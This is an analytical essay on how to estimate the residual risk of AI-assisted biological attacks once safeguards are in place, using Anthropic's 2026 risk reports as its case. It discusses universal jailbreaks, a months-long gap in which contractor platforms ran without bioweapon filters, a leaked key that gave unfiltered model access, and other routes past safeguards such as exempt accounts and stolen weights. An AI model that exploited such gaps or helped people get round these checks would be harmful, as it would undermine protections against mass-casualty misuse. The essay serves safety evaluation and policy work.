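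Even when everyone accepts the same range of estimates, someone still has to choose the threshold. For the model with 2 points of uplift in the earlier example, the $200 million safeguards would be worth their cost at the higher rate of attempts but not at the lower one. A threshold of 5 points could leave a dangerous model unprotected, while a threshold of half a point could burden users for little benefit. Koessler and colleagues think this choice depends on values as well as evidence, and that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to make it. Governments also have the intelligence about attackers, though companies know more about their own models.

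A developer that makes the estimate itself still has an incentive to choose a low one. Koessler and colleagues suggest involving more outside assessors and asking separate people to estimate separate stages of an attack, so that none of them controls the final number. The developer could also revise its estimates only on dates it announces in advance. It could then respond to new evidence about attackers, but it couldn't lower N in the week before a release.

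## Judging the risk that remains after the trigger

A capability threshold is most useful while some of a developer's models fall below it and others above. Once all the developer's leading models have crossed it, knowing that a model has crossed it no longer distinguishes safer releases from more dangerous ones.

Anthropic has been in this position since Claude Opus 4. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it now requires the ASL-3 safeguards for any model with similar or greater general ability, and saves its expensive planning trials for weaker models whose status is in doubt. It didn't run the trial on Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and reported Opus 4's score instead. The trigger could still distinguish Opus 4.6 from a small model such as Haiku 4.5, but not from Opus 4.5.

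Models above the threshold can still differ in residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

### Failures, attackers and harm

Without safeguards, a model adds N × u × D (attempts × uplift × damage) each year. With safeguards, the residual risk is roughly

N × a × u × D

where a is the chance that someone making an attempt gets the model's help anyway.

Suppose there is one attempted attack every 20 years, a successful attack does $1 trillion of damage, and a model without safeguards raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. That model adds $5 billion of expected damage a year. If one attacker in ten gets past its safeguards, $500 million of that remains. A newer model that raises the chance of success by twice as much, but has safeguards that only one attacker in fifty gets past, adds $200 million. The newer model is less dangerous even though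 it is more capable, so a capability test alone would not show which model poses more risk.

The value of a depends on how often the safeguards fail and on who can exploit those failures. A jailbreak that only a paid tester knows about doesn't help an attacker. A filter that is off for one group of users matters only if an attacker belongs to that group or can join it. The uplift may also be smaller after a jailbreak, since many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse.

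### The argument of February 2026

In February Anthropic rated its models' contribution to the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". It argued that the threat deserved priority, and then that little of that threat remained with its safeguards in place.

Past chemical and biological attacks have been rare and have killed few people, but Anthropic argues that a pandemic weapon could do so much damage that the expected harm is substantial even with relatively few attempts. This argument is probabilistic because it would fail if attempts were rare enough, but Anthropic doesn't say how rare. It cites Righetti's model, which contains estimates of this kind, but only to support the claim that AI could materially increase the likelihood of an attack.

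Anthropic acknowledges a great deal of uncertainty but says the potential scale of the damage is enough to warrant action. Taken alone, this is an argument from possibility, because it would be equally persuasive whether attempts happened once a year or once every thousand years. Anthropic's other reasons for giving the threat priority are that biological attacks are hard to defend against and may come without warning. These are good reasons to act early if the risk is large, but they aren't evidence that it is.

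Anthropic's argument about safeguards is more specific. It expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of dangerous questions without making the answers much worse. It had predicted that a highly effective one would be publicly available on at most 10 to 20% of days. As of February, it knew of none that had become public since May 2025. Unlike most of the other claims, this prediction could have been proved wrong by evidence.

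Even so, the share of days on which a jailbreak is available is not the same as *a*. A jailbreak available one day in ten would be available for about 18 days of a six-month project. If those days are scattered, a patient attacker could save up questions for them. Anthropic also concedes that someone might get a complete plan from a single session and then work without further help, and it has less confidence in its safeguards in that case. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) thinks one conversation could be enough, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems.

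Not finding a public jailbreak is reassuring only if the search is good. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people take part in an average month. But Mowshowitz concludes from the company's August report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. Fixing the jailbreaks also took longer than Anthropic had hoped.

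Anthropic had meanwhile given less priority to offline monitoring, in which slower but more accurate classifiers check conversations after the fact. In 2025 it had described this as a possible way to measure how often people discover jailbreaks, but by February it had decided the results weren't actionable enough. They might still have been the best available evidence about a, even if nobody could do much about individual results.

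Anthropic also lists seven other ways to get the model's help, one of which it redacts. An attacker might find a private jailbreak, buy one, steal the weights or misuse an account that is exempt from the filters. A single life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. Anthropic calls most of these routes unlikely, without saying how unlikely. If each of the seven independently had a 2 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 13 percent. At 0.2 percent each, it would be about 1.4 percent. Either chance per route could be called unlikely, but the residual risk is about nine times as high in the first case.

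### What the ratings leave unquantified

Mowshowitz points out that there seems to be no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk. Depending on the definition, the expected damage could differ by billions of dollars a year. Anthropic cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If "very low" means that its models add a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that costly, the expected damage is $16 billion a year. If it means 1 in 100,000, the expected damage is $160 million. A reader who knows only the rating can't tell whether an additional safeguard costing $1 billion a year would be worth the money.

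In August Anthropic noted that a 1 percent annual chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The example shows why small probabilities matter, but the 1 percent figure isn't an estimate of the actual probability.

Anthropic gave more numbers for novel weapons, even though it believes its models are below that threshold. Mowshowitz reports that its August estimates were a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given well-resourced actor would attempt to design such a weapon, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon or release it by accident. The overall estimate ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Multiplying the three ranges and assuming ten such actors gives the same totals.

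Mowshowitz thinks several of the numbers are too low. He argues that states would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed, and that the estimate for accidental release ignores history. He also objects to treating the top of the range as a cautious figure when the whole threat model is so uncertain. Because the estimates are numerical, he can dispute each step and say which way the total should move, which nobody can do with Anthropic's February rating for novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

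### The gap in the filters

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that the February report had missed. From May 2025, when Anthropic first used its bioweapon filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback on the answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

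A setting meant only for internal use caused this. It turned off both the filters' blocking and their logging, so finding the affected conversations later required searching the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers covered by its threshold for known weapons, and that an attacker could probably have been hired by one of the vendors, for example to do red-teaming.

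Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

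That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, so someone could have got a lot of help through many short conversations. The sample of red-teaming transcripts was also small. If one of the 378 transcripts had come from an attacker using red-teaming as cover, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8 percent chance of including it.

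The best reason to think the gap did no harm is that very few people want to carry out a biological attack. The highest rate in Righetti's central estimates is 0.3 attempts a year per million people, for experienced biologists. At that rate, a group of 50,000 would produce about one attempt every 67 years. This argument depends entirely on N, because the filters gave no protection in these conversations. It also assumes that contractors are no more likely than other people to attempt an attack, which would be false if attackers had learned of the gap and applied for the jobs.

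In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic to a separate problem, which the company confirmed. Through a flaw, a few people working for data-labelling vendors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

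Anthropic changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low", a change that both The Next Web and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) connect to the gap. Mowshowitz gives the August rating as low but not negligible. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere.

For example, suppose attackers have a 2 percent chance of getting help if the filters run everywhere, and a 50 percent chance if there is an undiscovered gap. A developer that sees a 5 percent chance of such a gap should estimate *a* as 4.4 percent. If finding one gap leads it to see a 30 percent chance of another, its estimate of *a* should rise to 16.4 percent. The residual risk has almost quadrupled, even though the developer has closed the gap it found and nobody is known to have misused it.

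### Safeguards that exist and safeguards that work

Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, including filters at least as robust as its first ones. During those eleven months, Anthropic had filters, kept improving them, and paid people to attack them, but none of this would have revealed that a large group of users never encountered a filter.

Anthropic checked for inconsistencies by regularly sending identical test questions through its own service and through the Amazon and Google cloud platforms, to see whether the filters blocked the same content on each. But in its February report, Anthropic did not treat the feedback platforms as a place where misuse could occur, so the checks covered only the routes it had identified. The gap had been open for about nine months when Anthropic said in a footnote that a period with the output filters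 down would be somewhat worse than one with a universal jailbreak available, and that it expected such events to be rare.

A developer can meet a commitment that requires filters with a filter that covers only 99 percent of users, and an attacker who can choose a route will look for the remaining 1 percent. It would be better to require the developer to list every way of reaching the model, including internal tools and contractors' accounts, and to test each with questions the filter should block. The developer should report how many tests failed, how long each failure lasted and how many people could have exploited it.

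The standard Anthropic recommends for the whole industry is already about results, since developers would have to make a strong argument that the risk won't rise significantly. In February Anthropic said it met this standard, but it was wrong about what its safeguards covered. Such an argument can only be as reliable as the developer's knowledge of its own systems, so someone else needs to check it.

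Few outsiders have reviewed these risk judgments. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, with access to unpublished material, but did not cover biological weapons. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of the August report either. GovAI considers the risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Self-reporting did work in this case to the extent that Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing failure and lowered its own grade. Punishing every such admission would give developers a reason not to look for failures.

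### What observed misuse reveals about attempts

The number of attempts directly affects residual risk, so evidence about attackers is useful to a developer at this stage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Biological misuse is one of the report's seven categories.

According to the broadcaster WDBO (2026), unnamed actors tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, and one request was for help making a virus more harmful. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* goes further, saying that scientific researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. The two accounts differ on intent, because research that could lead to a weapon may have another purpose. Scientists sometimes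 make a virus more dangerous to study how it might evolve or to test a vaccine.

Intent is easier to establish in Anthropic's cases of cybercrime and espionage, which have identifiable victims, than in a conversation about a virus. In one suspected Russian operation, the actor stole mailboxes and passwords, and Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that had been targeted. Anthropic can decide that a conversation about a virus breaks the rules without knowing whether the person is planning an attack, doing reckless research or working in a legitimate laboratory that never asked for an exemption. Authorities could find out more by contacting the laboratory, and Anthropic says it shares information with them where appropriate.

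How much one case should change an estimate of N depends heavily on this uncertainty. Suppose a developer thinks serious attempts are equally likely to occur once every 20 years or once every 200 years. An unmistakable attempt within nine months would make the higher rate about 91 percent likely. But if there was already a 90 percent chance of seeing an equally suspicious request in that time from a scientist with no plan to attack anyone, the higher rate would become only 50.1 percent likely. The developer should still investigate such a request, even though it barely changes the estimated rate.

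The published cases are also a poor basis for counting would-be attackers. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and says they aren't typical. It catches only some of the people who misuse its models, and it can't see what people do with open models on their own computers. Some people may never have approached Claude because they expected it to refuse. Asking for help also falls far short of trying to release a weapon.

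For estimating N, a regular count would be more useful than a few striking stories. A developer could publish how many accounts it investigated for biological misuse, how many belonged to identifiable laboratories, and how many people kept trying after a refusal. It should also report which model each person used and whether the filters worked. In February, for example, Haiku 4.5 had only Anthropic's lighter safeguards, so misuse of that model would be little evidence of how well the stronger safeguards work. None of the reported biological cases involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models.

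### Marginal and industry-wide risk

In February Anthropic judged the marginal risk to be very low but not negligible. It gave the same rating to the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own.

The second measure describes a hypothetical AI industry in which every developer behaves as Anthropic does, so it doesn't measure the industry's actual total risk. If one developer has no safeguards, that total could be high while both of Anthropic's ratings remain low.

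Suppose five developers have equally capable models, each with safeguards that an attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting past. If the safeguards fail independently and the attacker tries all five models, the chance of getting past at least one set of safeguards is about 23 percent. The fifth developer adds about four percentage points. If one of the others then removes its safeguards, the attacker's chance of getting help rises to 100 percent, and the fifth developer's marginal risk falls to zero even though its own safeguards haven't changed.

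If the same jailbreak works on every model, however, the attacker's chance stays at 5 percent no matter how many models there are, as long as all the developers keep their safeguards. Estimating the industry-wide risk therefore requires knowing how similar the safeguards are. Neither rating shows whether Anthropic made such an estimate.

Marginal risk measures how much a developer's own safeguard achieves today, which matters if the safeguard is expensive. The risk if every developer did the same is a better test of whether a practice is acceptable, because a developer can't pass it by pointing to a careless rival. A developer that reports both should also estimate the actual total risk, since that is what governments and the public face.

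### When to relax, tighten or retire a safeguard

Evidence should be able to justify either tightening or loosening a safeguard. In February Anthropic listed some of the changes it watches for, including changes in the number of potential attackers and in how long someone would need access to a model to benefit from it. It also watches for signs that jailbreaks sell for more than the bounty it pays for them. These are sensible things to monitor, but Anthropic doesn't say how large a change would lead it to act.

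The following rules would be a reasonable starting point.

| Finding | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| A new version of a filter blocks fewer harmless questions and stops harmful ones as reliably as before | Relax the filter |
| A large trial shows that a model gives novices almost no help | Retire the stronger safeguards for that model and weaker ones, and test again when better tools appear |
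| New controls on materials stop most attempts at another step | Relax the most expensive safeguards while the controls last |
| A universal jailbreak becomes public, or repairs take longer than planned | Tighten the filter, and limit access if the repair is slow |
| Some users turn out to have no filter | Close the gap, review past use and look for similar gaps |
| There is good evidence that a capable group is seeking help | Tighten the safeguards, starting with exempt accounts |
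| An open model offers the same help without safeguards | Keep the cheap safeguards and reconsider the expensive ones |
| Nobody has carried out an attack | Change nothing on this evidence alone |

Whether to relax a filter also depends on what users would gain. In the example where an unguarded model adds $5 billion of expected damage a year, raising *a* by one percentage point adds $50 million of expected damage a year. A change that raises *a* from 5 to 6 percent is therefore worth making if it saves researchers more than $50 million a year. If attempts are ten times rarer, the threshold falls to $5 million.

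Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology filter was a relaxation of this kind. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. That was the right thing to check, but outsiders would need to know how often the filter triggered on such content before and after the update to judge whether the gain for users was worth the added risk.

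Retiring a safeguard is harder under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic says the details of its protections for known weapons may change, but promises that the protections will remain at least as robust. It can therefore replace one measure with another, but has no obvious room to lower the protection of a model that is still above the threshold, even if good evidence showed that attempts were far rarer than expected.

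A quiet period is not good evidence of that, since several years without a successful attack are likely with or without the safeguards.
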